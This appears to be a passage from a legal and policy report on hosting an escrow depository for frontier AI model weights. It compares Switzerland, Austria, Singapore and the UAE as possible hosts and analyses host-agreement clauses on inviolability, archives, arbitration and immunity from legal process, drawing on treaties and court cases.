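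Sending the file over a network raises a further problem, which *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) describes as a choice between two old rules. Neutrals may leave their telegraph lines open to belligerents, but must not let belligerents carry weapons across neutral territory. Some scholars think certain cyberattacks are closer to weapons than to messages. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, records that states disagree too. France, for example, sees no breach when data passes through a neutral's network without affecting the neutral. Dahinden, in *Swiss Neutrality in the Age of Cyber Warfare*, warns that simple deductions from neutrality law cannot settle such questions.

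A permanent neutral would thus be wise to refuse any clause that requires its officials to open A's model for B during a war. The drafters could instead leave the decision entirely to the depository, or freeze all releases while any two members are fighting each other. A freeze is safer for H, but B would lose access just when it most wanted it.

### Switzerland

Either A or B is more likely to go to war with a third state than with the other, and Switzerland has already had to decide what neutrality means in that case. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, the Swiss government concluded that it could not license exports of war materiel to the United States while the conflict lasted, according to the Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026). Existing licences stayed valid because officials found them irrelevant to the war. Experts from three departments began regular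 reviews of other exports, including dual-use goods.

This should reassure China, since Switzerland applied its rules to the stronger and friendlier of the two rivals. It is less reassuring for an American developer, because Swiss export controls cover technology and know-how, according to the FDFA's *Export controls*. If officials classed weights as dual-use, a developer who asked for its own file back during such a war might have to wait for the experts' opinion.

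China's main worry would be sanctions. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* states that Switzerland "largely adopted" the EU's sanctions after Russia attacked Ukraine, and describes taking part in sanctions as compatible with neutrality. The Hague rules support that view, but Russia did not accept it. In August 2022 its foreign ministry refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. A host can therefore fail the first test even if it follows the law of neutrality.

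On 27 September 2026 the Swiss voted on the Neutrality Initiative, a stricter rule that would have banned sanctions on states at war, except UN sanctions and measures against sanctions evasion. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. Its supporters, led by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, argued that the country had moved too close to the EU and NATO, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026).

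Swiss voters rejected the neutrality initiative, with 70.1% of votes and every canton against it, on a turnout of about 47% (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said Switzerland would remain neutral and could continue to decide on sanctions case by case (Xinhua, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026).

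The result has limited importance for a depository. The initiative dealt with sanctions on belligerents, so it would not have stopped Switzerland from copying Western measures against Chinese AI companies in peacetime. It would have protected China only during a war, most plausibly one over Taiwan. China must now assume that in such a war the Federal Council would at least consider joining the sanctions.

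Nine weeks later, 54.3% of voters agreed to loosen the rules on arms exports. Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) says the change covers 36 partner states, including the United States. According to the Swiss government, a partner at war may keep receiving Swiss materiel if it does not use the materiel in that war and the law of neutrality allows the delivery. The amendment is about arms, and a file of weights would probably fall under other rules. Even so, a Chinese negotiator would notice that the partner states include the United States but not China.

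Popular votes are themselves a risk. The Swiss vote on national questions four times a year (Keaten, 2026, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*), and 100,000 signatures can force a vote on a constitutional amendment. Opponents could easily start an initiative to close a depository holding foreign AI. In both neutrality votes of 2026, however, the government got the result it wanted.

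Switzerland also depends on both rivals, and its dependence on A is more visible. In *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral in the AI race?*, Ibrahim (2026) asks whether a country that relies on American and Chinese technology can still be neutral. Switzerland has spent millions to reduce its dependence on American technology companies, but in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, Ibrahim (2025) reports that many still consider real independence in AI out of reach.

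A can also use trade to apply pressure. The United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed that November to cut it to 15%. A planned upgrade of Switzerland's free-trade agreement with China could bring American reprisals (Allen, 2026, *Is closer trade with China worth the risk of annoying the US?*). China will also remember Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher-machine company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned.

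Switzerland does best on law and experience. Its Host State Act is already in place, and Geneva has housed international organisations for more than a century. In May 2025 American and Chinese officials chose the city for the talks that produced a truce in their tariff war. In *The Trust Layer*, Gretzinger thinks Switzerland can give an international AI trust body a charter and credibility, but would put the data centres in the EU, which has more electricity and a large market in which to enforce the body's standards. A depository that only stores files does not need to be split between two locations.

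The Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 would be a convenient place for a group of states to adopt the declaration that could count as recognition under the Host State Act. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, sets the priorities of using AI for prosperity and keeping it trustworthy and safe, but does not mention custody of models. A and B could raise the idea of a declaration in the consultations that the organisers plan for the preceding months.

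### Austria

Austria declared permanent neutrality in a constitutional law of 26 October 1955, passed after the Allied occupation ended. In the same law, it promised never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its territory. If American and Chinese soldiers guarded the vault, opponents could call it a foreign base. Civilian guards would avoid most of that argument.

Austria's record as a host is nearly as strong as Switzerland's. The IAEA has had its seat in Vienna since 1957, so American and Soviet officials worked with the same nuclear agency there for the rest of the Cold War. Iran and six world powers concluded their 2015 nuclear agreement in the city. Austria also has a general statute on host privileges, the *Amtssitzgesetz* of 2021, so a depository would not need a law of its own.

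The difficulty with Austria is its EU membership. EU sanctions regulations apply directly in Austria, whereas Switzerland decides whether to copy each EU sanction. The Austrian constitution expressly allows the country to take part in EU measures that restrict or end trade with another state. Austria can veto new sanctions because member governments adopt them unanimously, but it would have to block the other 26 members, 23 of which are in NATO, for the sake of one depository.

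EU law could also delay a release. The 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence to send listed software or technology out of the EU, including by electronic transfer. If the list covered A's weights, the depository would need a licence or an exemption to send them from Vienna to Beijing, or back to California. Austria and Switzerland differ less on export controls than on sanctions. The Swiss government says EU members apply internationally harmonised control lists and the same export control principles as Switzerland. But Switzerland can change its law to accommodate a depository, while Austria would need the consent of EU institutions.

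Austria's espionage law has been unusually narrow. Section 256 of the criminal code punishes secret intelligence work only if it is to the detriment of Austria, so it allowed foreign services to spy on one another and on international organisations in Vienna. In March 2024 police arrested Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence officer suspected of spying for Russia. The justice minister then proposed extending the offence to spying on international organisations based in the country.

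A and B should check the wording of Austria's espionage law in force when they sign, and add their own safeguard to the host agreement. Austria could promise to prosecute anyone who spies on the depository, even if the spying doesn't harm Austria. Without that promise, Austrian police might have no case against a Chinese or American agent who bribed a technician.

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

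Singapore works hard to stay on good terms with both China and the United States, though it is not permanently neutral. China is its largest trading partner, and American ships and aircraft use its bases under an agreement that runs to 2035. It hosted the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, and INTERPOL's innovation centre has operated there since 2015. A long-standing statute lets the government grant immunities to international organisations.

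In 2022 Singapore imposed its own sanctions and export controls on Russia without a UN mandate, so China could not count on it to stay out of a future sanctions campaign. Singapore is also short of land and power. The government paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and in 2024 it planned to release only about 300 megawatts of extra capacity in the near term. That would be ample for a vault but not for a site where states trained their models.

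The United Arab Emirates has the opposite strengths. It has the electricity and land for very large data centres, did not join the sanctions on Russia, and has brokered prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. It also hosts the International Renewable Energy Agency in Abu Dhabi. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the UAE will host the next one in 2028.

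But the UAE's AI industry runs on American chips that need export licences, and US forces use an air base outside Abu Dhabi. American officials have long worried that technology sent to the Emirates will reach China. Each rival could therefore suspect that the other had better access. The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the region in March 2026 also count heavily against locating a vault there if it is meant to survive a crisis.

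### How much power the host would gain

Harack and colleagues suggest that a neutral state might be "one of the best overall options" for hosting verification facilities. Apart from the security of the information inside, they see no reason to think that such a site would give its host significant diplomatic or military power. If they are right, A and B need not worry much about making H too important.

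The argument mostly holds for a sealed vault. If H has the encrypted file but no key share on its territory, it cannot read the 2 terabytes of data. It can still interrupt the work. Harack and colleagues note that a host can limit which staff and equipment reach a site, and can monitor the signals that come out of it. H could refuse an inspector a visa or hold a replacement disk in customs for a month.

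The United States used this kind of power as host of the United Nations in 1988, when it denied Yasser Arafat a visa to address the General Assembly in New York. The refusal caused inconvenience, but Arafat was still able to speak because the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. If A and B keep a spare copy of the encrypted file in another country, they can move elsewhere too, which makes H's threats much weaker.

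The argument is much weaker for the larger site where states would train and run models. The chips that deter a state from leaving the agreement would also give H leverage over that state. By threatening to close the site, H would put at risk billions of dollars' worth of hardware that nobody could move quickly. Harack and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest spreading facilities across several countries.

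Their exception for the security of information is also more important for a depository, which might hold A's best model for years. If H obtained two key shares, it would have a frontier model, which is a form of power. H could gain much more by taking the model than by guarding it, so no key share should be kept in the same country as the file.

The report's judgement that a neutral host is among the best options rests mainly on what each rival would fear about a site on the other's territory. Alternatively, each rival, A and B, could host a vault holding the other's model. The risk would be equal, which might appeal to military planners. But B would then have A's encrypted file and its own key share at home, and would need only one more share to open A's model. If the file were in a neutral country, B would have to obtain it as well.

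### Scoring the candidates

The scores below run from 0 (fails) to 3 (strong). They are judgements for the running example, with the United States as A, China as B, and no key share in the host state. A total would be misleading, because a 0 for acceptability rules a state out whatever its other scores. The scores also depend on the rivals. Switzerland and Austria would probably score 0 in the first row if B were Russia, and the Emirates would look much better.

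| Test | Switzerland | Austria | Singapore | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to both | 2: hosted the 2025 tariff talks, but leans West | 1: China would be relying on an EU member | 2: good relations with both | 1: each rival suspects the other's influence |
| Independent of sanctions and intelligence ties | 2: chooses its own sanctions and applied neutrality to the US; Crypto AG counts against it | 1: EU sanctions apply directly; espionage law has been narrow | 1: sanctioned Russia on its own initiative; hosts US forces | 1: stayed out of Russia sanctions, but needs US chips and hosts US forces |
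| Law that can grant the status | 3: detailed statute, several routes | 2: general statute, but EU law limits exemptions | 2: statute for international organisations | 2: can grant it by individual agreement |
| Record as host | 3: more than a century in Geneva | 3: IAEA since 1957 | 2: INTERPOL centre, major summits | 1: one large agency, shorter record |
| Physical security | 3: far from likely fronts, suitable underground sites | 2: similar location, but a long-standing centre for spies | 2: well policed, but very small | 1: recent strikes on data centres in the region |
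| Power for running models | 2: enough for testing, difficult for large-scale training | 2: much the same | 1: scarce land and electricity | 3: plentiful |
| Best use | First choice for a sealed vault | Reserve, if the EU grants exemptions | Reserve, if China rejects Europe | Large computing site, if both rivals accept the risk |

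## Making the premises and files inviolable

Whichever host A and B choose, the vault's legal protection will depend on the wording of the host agreement. The negotiators have three useful models. The oldest is the agreement the United Nations (1946) made with Switzerland when the UN took over from the League of Nations. The second is the headquarters agreement Austria signed in December 1957, printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The third, the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* of June 2017, is the only one written for servers, but it protects one state's data, whereas a depository would hold data for rivals.

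### Why embassy law was not enough for servers

Estonia has no paper copies of its laws, land registry and other key records. In April 2007 a cyberattack shut down government, bank and media websites there, and the government later decided to keep some data outside the country. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017), early planners wondered whether data abroad could have the same immunity as papers in a diplomatic pouch. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects the pouch, along with an embassy's premises and archives.

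In the preamble to their agreement, Estonia and Luxembourg called the convention "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data, but gave no reasons. Laura Kask, a legal officer in the Estonian government's technology office, told Microsoft that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out whether it applied. Ian Walden, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, thought one could read the convention as covering data stored abroad, but doubted anyone could enforce it.

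A court might have found that the convention's wording did not cover the backup servers. The convention covers premises that a state uses for a diplomatic mission, whose functions include representing the state and negotiating with the host, and the servers do neither. It also covers the archives "of the mission", but a land register belongs to the authorities in Tallinn rather than the ambassador in Luxembourg. A depository is even less like an embassy because it represents no state.

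Under the 2017 agreement, Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated room in a data centre, and Estonia owns the equipment in it. The Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), the parliamentary file on the agreement, states that the centre is not legally an embassy, although its privileges are modelled on an embassy's. The privileges cover premises, equipment and data, but not people. The file also rates the risk of an online attack as fairly low, because the centre would have no internet connection.

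Committee minutes in the same file record that private companies cannot have this immunity (the printed word is "unité", evidently a slip for "immunité"). A's developer therefore could not rent a room on Estonia's terms. The protected party would have to be a state or an international organisation.

Such an agreement also does not make a server room foreign territory. International and EU law govern the Estonian agreement, but Luxembourg's law still supplements them. Austria even recognised the "extraterritoriality" of the IAEA's seat, yet Austrian law applies there unless Austria's agreement with the IAEA or an IAEA regulation provides otherwise.

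The power to make those regulations is worth copying. The IAEA may issue any rule it needs to do its work inside the seat, and inconsistent Austrian laws do not apply there. If Austria objects, the IAEA's rule stays in force until arbitrators decide. A depository with the same power could exempt itself from a new law in H that required data centres to install monitoring equipment.

### Who may enter

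The Swiss text has one short sentence making the UN's premises inviolable. It doesn't specify who can consent to a visit, and it has no rule on emergencies or police protection. A new depository would not have the eighty years of practice in Geneva that the UN can use to fill these gaps.

Under the IAEA's more precise agreement, Austrian officials may enter to perform their duties only with the Director General's consent and on the Director General's conditions. Nobody may serve court papers or seize private property inside without the same consent. The Estonian text requires administrative, judicial, military and police officials to get approval from Estonia's authorised representative before entering. It also exempts the room from search, requisition, attachment (freezing property for a creditor) and execution (taking property to satisfy a judgment).

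The depository needs a different rule on who can consent. If the director alone can let the police in, anyone who wants the file needs to bribe or threaten only one person. The agreement could let the director admit officials to the offices, but require A and B to consent as well before anyone enters the vault.

A modern clause should also cover officials who try to get the data without entering the premises. Police might get a warrant to search the machines remotely, or a court might order the internet provider to copy the traffic. The Estonian ban on searches probably covers a remote search, and Austria promised that the IAEA's property would be immune from search and "any other form of interference". But the drafters of that 1957 promise were not thinking about network access, so the depository's agreement should mention it explicitly.

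### Fires and other emergencies

Under the Estonian agreement, Luxembourg may presume consent to enter if a fire or other emergency requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The IAEA's agreement requires it to accept reasonable fire and sanitary regulations but does not let the host presume consent. The Vienna Convention of 1961 does not either, because its drafters feared that hosts would abuse an exception. The 1963 convention on consulates allows hosts to presume consent in fires and other disasters.

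The fear of abuse was reasonable. When the American embassy in Moscow caught fire in August 1977, American diplomats believed that some of the firefighters were KGB officers. Diplomats who keep their files on paper have to weigh that risk against losing the files. A depository with a second encrypted copy in another country can let its disks burn without losing the files.

H will still want to save lives and stop the fire spreading to the neighbours. A workable clause would presume consent to entry only for those two purposes, and only until the danger had passed. Guards from A and B could accompany the fire crew, who would have no right to open or remove a storage device. Afterwards the depository could check the files against their recorded hashes, which would reveal a swapped or altered file but not a copied one.

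The words "other emergencies" are too broad for an AI depository. If newspapers reported that A's model could design a pathogen, H's interior minister could call the file itself a danger to safety. The agreement should therefore limit presumed consent to physical dangers such as fire, flood and structural collapse.

The Austrian text offers a better procedure for other security concerns. If Austria thinks its security requires precautions that affect the agreement, it must approach the IAEA quickly so that the two can agree on the measures. The IAEA must cooperate to avoid prejudicing Austria's security. This procedure lets H raise its concerns without giving its police access to the building.

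### Protection and power supply

Austria's agreement with the IAEA spells out the host's duty to keep other people out, which the Swiss text does not. Austria must exercise due diligence against intruders and disturbances, police the boundary of the IAEA's seat, and send officers inside if the Director General asks. Due diligence requires reasonable effort, so Austria would not break the agreement merely because a skilled burglar got in.

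Luxembourg promised to take all appropriate measures against intrusion or damage, and measures count as appropriate if they match the protection it gives itself. In its commentary in the Chamber of Deputies' file, the government interprets this as a guarantee that the building meets NATO's physical security standards. China would be unlikely to accept that benchmark. A and B could instead annex a technical standard they have both approved and require H to meet either that standard or the one H applies to its own most secret records, whichever is higher.

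In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that Iran had breached its obligations even before its government endorsed the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, because it had failed to protect the embassy from them.

H could also disable the depository by cutting off its electricity. Under the Austrian text, Austria must use its powers to see that the IAEA gets electricity, water and other services, and in a shortage must treat the IAEA's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies. The Estonian agreement, although written for a data centre, makes a similar promise only for communications. A power cut would be a nuisance for a sealed vault, but it would stop a model test halfway through.

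### Encrypted communication

All three agreements allow coded messages and protect official communications from censorship. Censorship usually means blocking or altering a message, so a host could argue that silently copying the traffic doesn't count. The Austrian text rules out that argument by also prohibiting any other form of interception. The Estonian text does much the same by protecting the confidentiality of communications, and it extends that protection to data storage devices.

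Both organisations may also send material by courier or in sealed bags with diplomatic protection, so A's file could reach the vault on a disk instead of over a network. A's export law would still apply before the disk left the country.

Estonia may use any encryption "in its official communications", but a file stored on a disk for five years may not count as a communication. The depository's agreement should therefore add a separate right to store encrypted material, and bar H from demanding a key or requiring a weaker cipher.

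### Arbitration when the host disagrees

If H and the depository disagree about the agreement, H's courts should not make the final decision. All three texts refer such disputes to three arbitrators, but they differ in how easily a host could stall. Under the Swiss text, each side appoints one arbitrator and the President of the International Court of Justice appoints the third. Under the Austrian text, the first two arbitrators choose the third, and the President appoints one only if they have not agreed after six months.

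Neither text provides for a host that refuses to appoint its own arbitrator. The International Court of Justice considered this problem in 1950, when Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to appoint members to the commissions set up by their peace treaties. The Court advised that the UN Secretary-General could not overcome the refusal by appointing the third member.

The Estonian agreement closes the gap. Each party has two months to appoint an arbitrator. If any arbitrator has still not been appointed three months after the request, either party may ask the President of the Court to make the appointment. If the President is a national of either party, the task passes to the Vice-President and then to the next most senior eligible judge.

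The depository's agreement should exclude nationals of A and B as well as H. Joan Donoghue, an American, was President of the Court from 2021 to 2024, and Xue Hanqin of China was Vice-President until 2021.

Even the faster procedure could take three months or more to start, and by then H could have copied the disks. The agreement should therefore require H to keep out until the arbitrators have ruled. The IAEA's rule that its own regulations prevail during a dispute is a good precedent.

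### Are A's weights the depository's archives?

Making the premises inviolable keeps the police out of the building, but it does not clearly prevent a judge from ordering the director to bring the file to court, or protect a disk in a van on the way from the airport. The archives clause has to provide that protection, and it is uncertain whether the clause covers A's weights.

An organisation's archives are ordinarily the papers it writes or receives in the course of its work. The depository holds A's encrypted weights for someone else, as a bank holds a customer's painting in its vault, and nobody would call the painting part of the bank's archives. A prosecutor in H could therefore accept that the depository's minutes and access logs are inviolable and still demand the encrypted weights as the property of an American company.

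The depository could argue functional necessity in reply, since custody is its whole job. The argument is good, but it would be safer not to have to make it in court.

The United Nations' agreement with Switzerland solves much of the problem. It protects the UN's archives and "all documents belonging to it or held by it in Switzerland". The word "or" matters because the depository can hold a file without owning it. But a judge might hesitate to apply the word "documents" to a trillion numbers, and the restriction to Switzerland leaves out a disk that the depository has sent abroad.

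Austria's agreement also covers records "belonging to or held by" the IAEA and makes its archives inviolable wherever they are. The agreement's list of media ends with films and sound recordings, but the list begins with "includes", so it can also cover newer media.

The Estonian agreement handles the technology better. It treats all data and information systems "stored by the Republic of Estonia" in the room as Estonia's archives, so a database is covered whether or not it counts as a document. But the clause protects only what Estonia stores, and adapting it for an escrow creates problems.

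If the drafters replace "Estonia" with "the depository", H could argue that A's engineers, not the depository, stored the weights by copying them onto the disk. If the drafters use "A" instead, the weights become A's archives, and A could ask H's courts to block an agreed release to B by claiming that the depository and B were violating those archives. The Estonian wording works because Estonia owns the data, uses it and decides who sees it, whereas an escrow deliberately divides those roles.

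### What courts have protected

The broadest reading of "archives" comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016). A World Bank unit had investigated claims that representatives of the engineering company SNC-Lavalin planned to bribe Bangladeshi officials over a contract for the Padma bridge. It shared some information with the Canadian police, who used this and other evidence to get permission for wiretaps. Four men charged with bribery wanted more of the Bank's records to challenge the wiretaps, and the trial judge ordered two of the Bank's investigators to appear and produce them.

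The Supreme Court set that order aside. Two of the Bank's constituent organisations have founding treaties that make their archives inviolable. The judges held that this protection covered the entire collection of stored documents and barred compelled production as well as search and seizure. The Bank had not lost the protection by helping the police, because archival immunity cannot be waived.

The ruling helps the depository because the Court looked at what the Bank had stored and did not limit protection to papers the Bank had written. Some of the material came from outside. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court Sustains Protections for World Bank Information Sharing* recounts that the unit received information about the alleged corruption in March 2011, before starting its own investigation. But the Bank received that information for its own use, whereas the depository would keep A's file for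 A and B, a situation the Canadian judges did not have to consider.

The best support for including the weights comes from a British case about a leaked American cable. Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean between 1971 and 1973, and in 2010 it created a marine reserve there with a ban on commercial fishing. Olivier Bancoult, chair of the Chagos Refugees Group, argued that the reserve's real purpose was to stop the islanders returning. His main evidence was a May 2009 cable from the American embassy in London, obtained by WikiLeaks, about a meeting with British officials. The British government objected that the cable belonged to the embassy's inviolable archives.

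The UK Supreme Court unanimously held in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) that the cable was admissible. It had probably leaked from the State Department or another recipient, so it was not in the London embassy's archives, and newspapers had in any case published it. Bancoult still lost the appeal because most of the judges thought the cable could not have changed the outcome.

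For a depository, the reasoning matters more than the result. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Sumption held that a document is in a mission's archives, whatever its origin or contents, if the mission's staff control it, either directly or through the terms on which they passed it on. Under that test, it would not matter that A's developer had made the weights.

The depository probably controls an encrypted file because it decides who can reach the disk, even though it cannot decrypt the file with its single key share. A prosecutor could argue otherwise, and neither Lord Sumption's judgment, which concerned embassies, nor the Canadian ruling binds a court in Switzerland or Austria. The host agreement should therefore settle the point explicitly.

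### Leaks

Suppose a technician sells A's test results to a newspaper, and one of A's competitors wants to use them in a lawsuit in H. The host's police have broken no rule. Some lawyers, notably F. A. Mann, thought inviolability did not apply to such a case because it restrains only officials.

The House of Lords rejected that argument in December 1987, in *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* (No 2). The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation based in London, had collapsed with huge debts, and metal traders were suing one another over the losses. The council intervened to keep its documents out of the case. It alleged that outsiders had stolen some of them, copied them illicitly, or obtained them by bribing or deceiving its staff.

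Lord Bridge held that inviolability protects the privacy of an organisation's papers, so a court must not help a thief, or someone who gets a document from the thief, by admitting the document in evidence. The UK Supreme Court approved this reasoning in *Bancoult*. But Lord Bridge's rule applies only if the recipient knew that the supplier had no authority to hand the document over.

The council gained little from the principle, because the Lords found that its staff had authority to supply the disputed documents. In dealings with outsiders, an employee who appears to have authority can be treated as having it. The depository should therefore publish a rule that nobody can release material alone, and name the officers who must act together. A buyer who obtained material from a single technician would then struggle to claim that the technician appeared to have authority.

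In *Bancoult*, Lord Mance held that a document can lose its inviolability if its contents become widely available, even if someone took it from the archives wrongfully. If A's readable weights appeared on a file-sharing network, H's courts might well stop treating them as protected. If only the encrypted file appeared, the contents would still be secret, so the depository would have a good argument that the file was still inviolable.

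A more worrying exception concerns national security. In the 1946 Canadian case *Rex v Rose*, the prosecution relied on papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy. The court admitted them, partly on the ground that a state has a right of self-preservation. Lord Mance called the decision controversial, but he did not rule out an exception in extraordinary circumstances of that kind. A government could easily claim that a frontier AI model created such circumstances. The host agreement should exclude any security exception to the archives clause and require H to use the consultation procedure borrowed from Austria instead.

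### Copies and files shared with inspectors

A backup on a second disk in the vault is as well protected as the copy on the first. The UK Supreme Court treated it as obvious that copies of archived documents are inviolable too. H's agreement does not protect A's original in California, nor should it, because depositing a copy should not put A's developer beyond the reach of American courts.

The protection is different for copies the depository gives to someone else. In *Wallace*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a copy sent outside is no longer part of the archives, although the document still on file remains protected. A court could therefore have ordered the Canadian police to produce the papers they had received from the Bank, but this would not have given anyone access to the rest of the Bank's collection.

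Member states count as outsiders too. One question in *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc. and Another v. Maclaine Watson & Co. Ltd* (1987) was whether a document that the Tin Council sent to a member still belonged to the council. The Lords held that it did not, because the council was a separate legal person from its members. This is a problem for any treaty that requires automatic sharing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would forward what it receives to the United States and China, and each forwarded copy would stop being part of the body's archives when it arrived.

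Inspectors are a harder case because they work with the files without owning them. If B's engineers test A's model on the depository's machines, everything they see on the screen is still part of the archives. If they take the full test log to their hotel on a laptop, the log would probably no longer be part of the archives under the Canadian rule. Lord Sumption's test would still protect it if the depository had lent it on terms that kept it under its control. Lady Hale, in the same case, thought confidentiality markings could be one of those terms.

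B's inspectors should take away only a short result that A has already agreed to disclose. Raw logs, which may reveal how A built the model, should stay on the depository's machines. If a disk has to go out for repair, it should carry a label and a written loan agreement identifying it as part of the archives.

### A definition for the running example

The following clause combines the Swiss and Austrian idea of holding with the Estonian coverage of data, and adds rules for copies:

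> The archives of the Depository are all information, in any form or medium, and all objects storing it, that belong to the Depository or that it holds, directly or through others, for the purposes of the Treaty. Information is included regardless of who owns it or whether the Depository can read it. The archives include model weights, training records, hashes, test results and key shares, encrypted or not, and every copy that the Depository holds or lends on terms that keep it under the Depository's control. A copy leaves the archives only when the Depository releases it under the Treaty, and its release does not affect any other copy. The archives are inviolable wherever they are. No authority or court of H may demand, copy or use them without consent given under the Treaty.

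| Phrase | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "in any form or medium" | Nobody has to persuade a judge that a file of weights is a "document". |
| "all objects storing it" | The disk has the same protection as the data, so a creditor cannot take it as ordinary hardware. |
| "belong to the Depository or that it holds" | A's developer can keep ownership of the weights without weakening their protection. |
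| "directly or through others" | This covers a courier, a repair company or a contractor with a backup disk in H. |
| "for the purposes of the Treaty" | An employee's private files stay outside, as do business records that a developer wants to hide from a tax inspector. |
| "who owns the information or whether the Depository can read it" | H cannot argue that the file is only A's property, or that encryption leaves the depository without control. |
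| "key shares" | The plan keeps every share out of H, but one might pass through the airport or arrive by mistake. |
| "lends on terms that keep it under the Depository's control" | Material in an inspector's hands stays protected, which might not be so under the Canadian rule. |
| "only when the Depository releases it" | Theft does not end the protection, and neither does publication. |
| "does not affect any other copy" | Giving B one test result does not open the rest of the file. |
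| "wherever they are" | The clause protects a disk in a van, and stops H's courts from using a copy that someone has taken abroad. |
| "demand, copy or use" | This covers a court order, a remote search and the use of leaked material as evidence. |
| "consent given under the Treaty" | The director cannot give the file away alone, and A cannot veto a release that the treaty allows. |

A fourth country that houses a spare file or a key share would have to accept the same clause in a separate agreement.

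H will probably object to protecting material that anyone can download. A and B can safely accept an exception for it, provided the exception covers only the published information and gives H no right to search the vault for the rest.

H's more serious objection will be that it can't tell what it is protecting. An encrypted disk might hold A's weights or stolen medical records. The phrase "for the purposes of the Treaty" excludes the medical records from protection, but H can't check for them without opening the disk's files. The depository could give H a register listing each deposit's date, size, type and hash, and a certificate from the inspectors who tested the model before A sealed it.

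If H still suspected abuse, it could follow the IAEA's procedure, under which Austria must first consult the agency and then go to arbitration. The arbitrators could ask A and B to decrypt the disputed file in front of a neutral expert. H would learn whether the file was a genuine deposit without ever receiving a readable copy.

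## Limiting lawsuits, court orders and creditors' claims

The archives clause would stop a court from demanding the file, but people could still sue the depository, and most of them would have no interest in the treaty. Suppose the depository is in Switzerland and holds the file. A novelist who is suing A's developer for copyright infringement asks for the weights as evidence that the model memorised her books. If the developer goes bankrupt, a bank that lent it money may try to have the deposited copy seized and sold. A dismissed technician sues the depository to get his job back. A data-protection authority demands to see the training records because they contain people's private messages.

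### Suit, enforcement and waiver

Immunity from suit prevents judges from ordering the depository to pay a claim, such as a builder's unpaid bill, but the depository still owes the money. Immunity from enforcement is separate. It prevents courts from seizing the depository's property after a judgment or freezing it beforehand.

Waiving, or giving up, immunity from suit does not usually waive immunity from enforcement. Under the UN's 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities, no waiver extends to enforcement, so a builder whom the UN allowed to sue could win the case and still be unable to seize UN property to collect the money.

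The UN has absolute immunity, which covers every kind of claim, including commercial ones, unless the UN expressly waives it in a particular case. Many host agreements copy this formula. Most countries now give foreign governments only restrictive immunity, which covers official acts but not commercial ones such as hiring a caterer.

With absolute immunity in Switzerland, the depository could probably turn away all four claimants. Its immunity should cover "every form of legal process", as the UN's does, rather than "every form of judicial process", as the International Monetary Fund's does. A data-protection authority is not a court, so it could argue that its orders are not judicial process. Swiss data-protection law already exempts bodies that have immunity from jurisdiction under the Host State Act, but a quasi-governmental organisation without that immunity would not qualify.

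Protecting against the bank's claim requires more careful drafting, because the bank is seeking the developer's property while the depository holds it. Immunity clauses often protect only an organisation's own property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Courts can ordinarily order a third party to surrender a debtor's property. Immunity from legal process should block such an order against the depository, but the bank could argue that its claim is against the developer and that the weights never belonged to the depository. The host agreement should therefore extend immunity from enforcement to everything the depository holds for the treaty, whoever owns it.

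American bankruptcy law would encourage the bank, because it gathers a debtor's property for creditors wherever that property is. The bankruptcy trustee might also try to stop B from testing the model, since buyers could pay less for a model that a rival had examined. But the creditors don't need the deposited copy to get paid, because the trustee can sell the developer's original, which is still in California, together with the code and any patents.

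Creditors pursue property held in escrow. The Supreme group, which had supplied fuel for NATO's mission in Afghanistan, persuaded a Dutch court to freeze a related escrow account in Belgium. SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, relied on its immunity from enforcement, and the Dutch courts lifted the freeze.

Rather than sue the depository, the novelist can more easily ask an American judge to order the developer to produce its own copy of the weights. The judge's power also covers documents within the developer's control, which can include those it has a right to get back from someone else. If the deposit terms let the developer withdraw its file at will, the judge could order it to do so.

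The depository could help the novelist without opening the vault. It could certify the hash of the deposited file, so her experts could check whether the developer had produced the same model. If the developer had deleted its original, the deposited copy might be the only evidence left. The treaty could then let a neutral expert run agreed tests inside the vault and report only the results.

### What changes with an office in the United States

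The depository might want an office in San Francisco to receive files from American developers. That would leave it with a weaker form of immunity.

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, which at the time had almost absolute immunity in American courts. The State Department adopted the restrictive approach in 1952, and Congress put it into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976. For decades it was unclear whether organisations had kept the older, broader immunity.

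The test case concerned a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's sister organisation for private investment, lent $450 million to the company behind the plant in 2008. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington over the plant's pollution. The IFC's own audit had criticised its supervision of the project.

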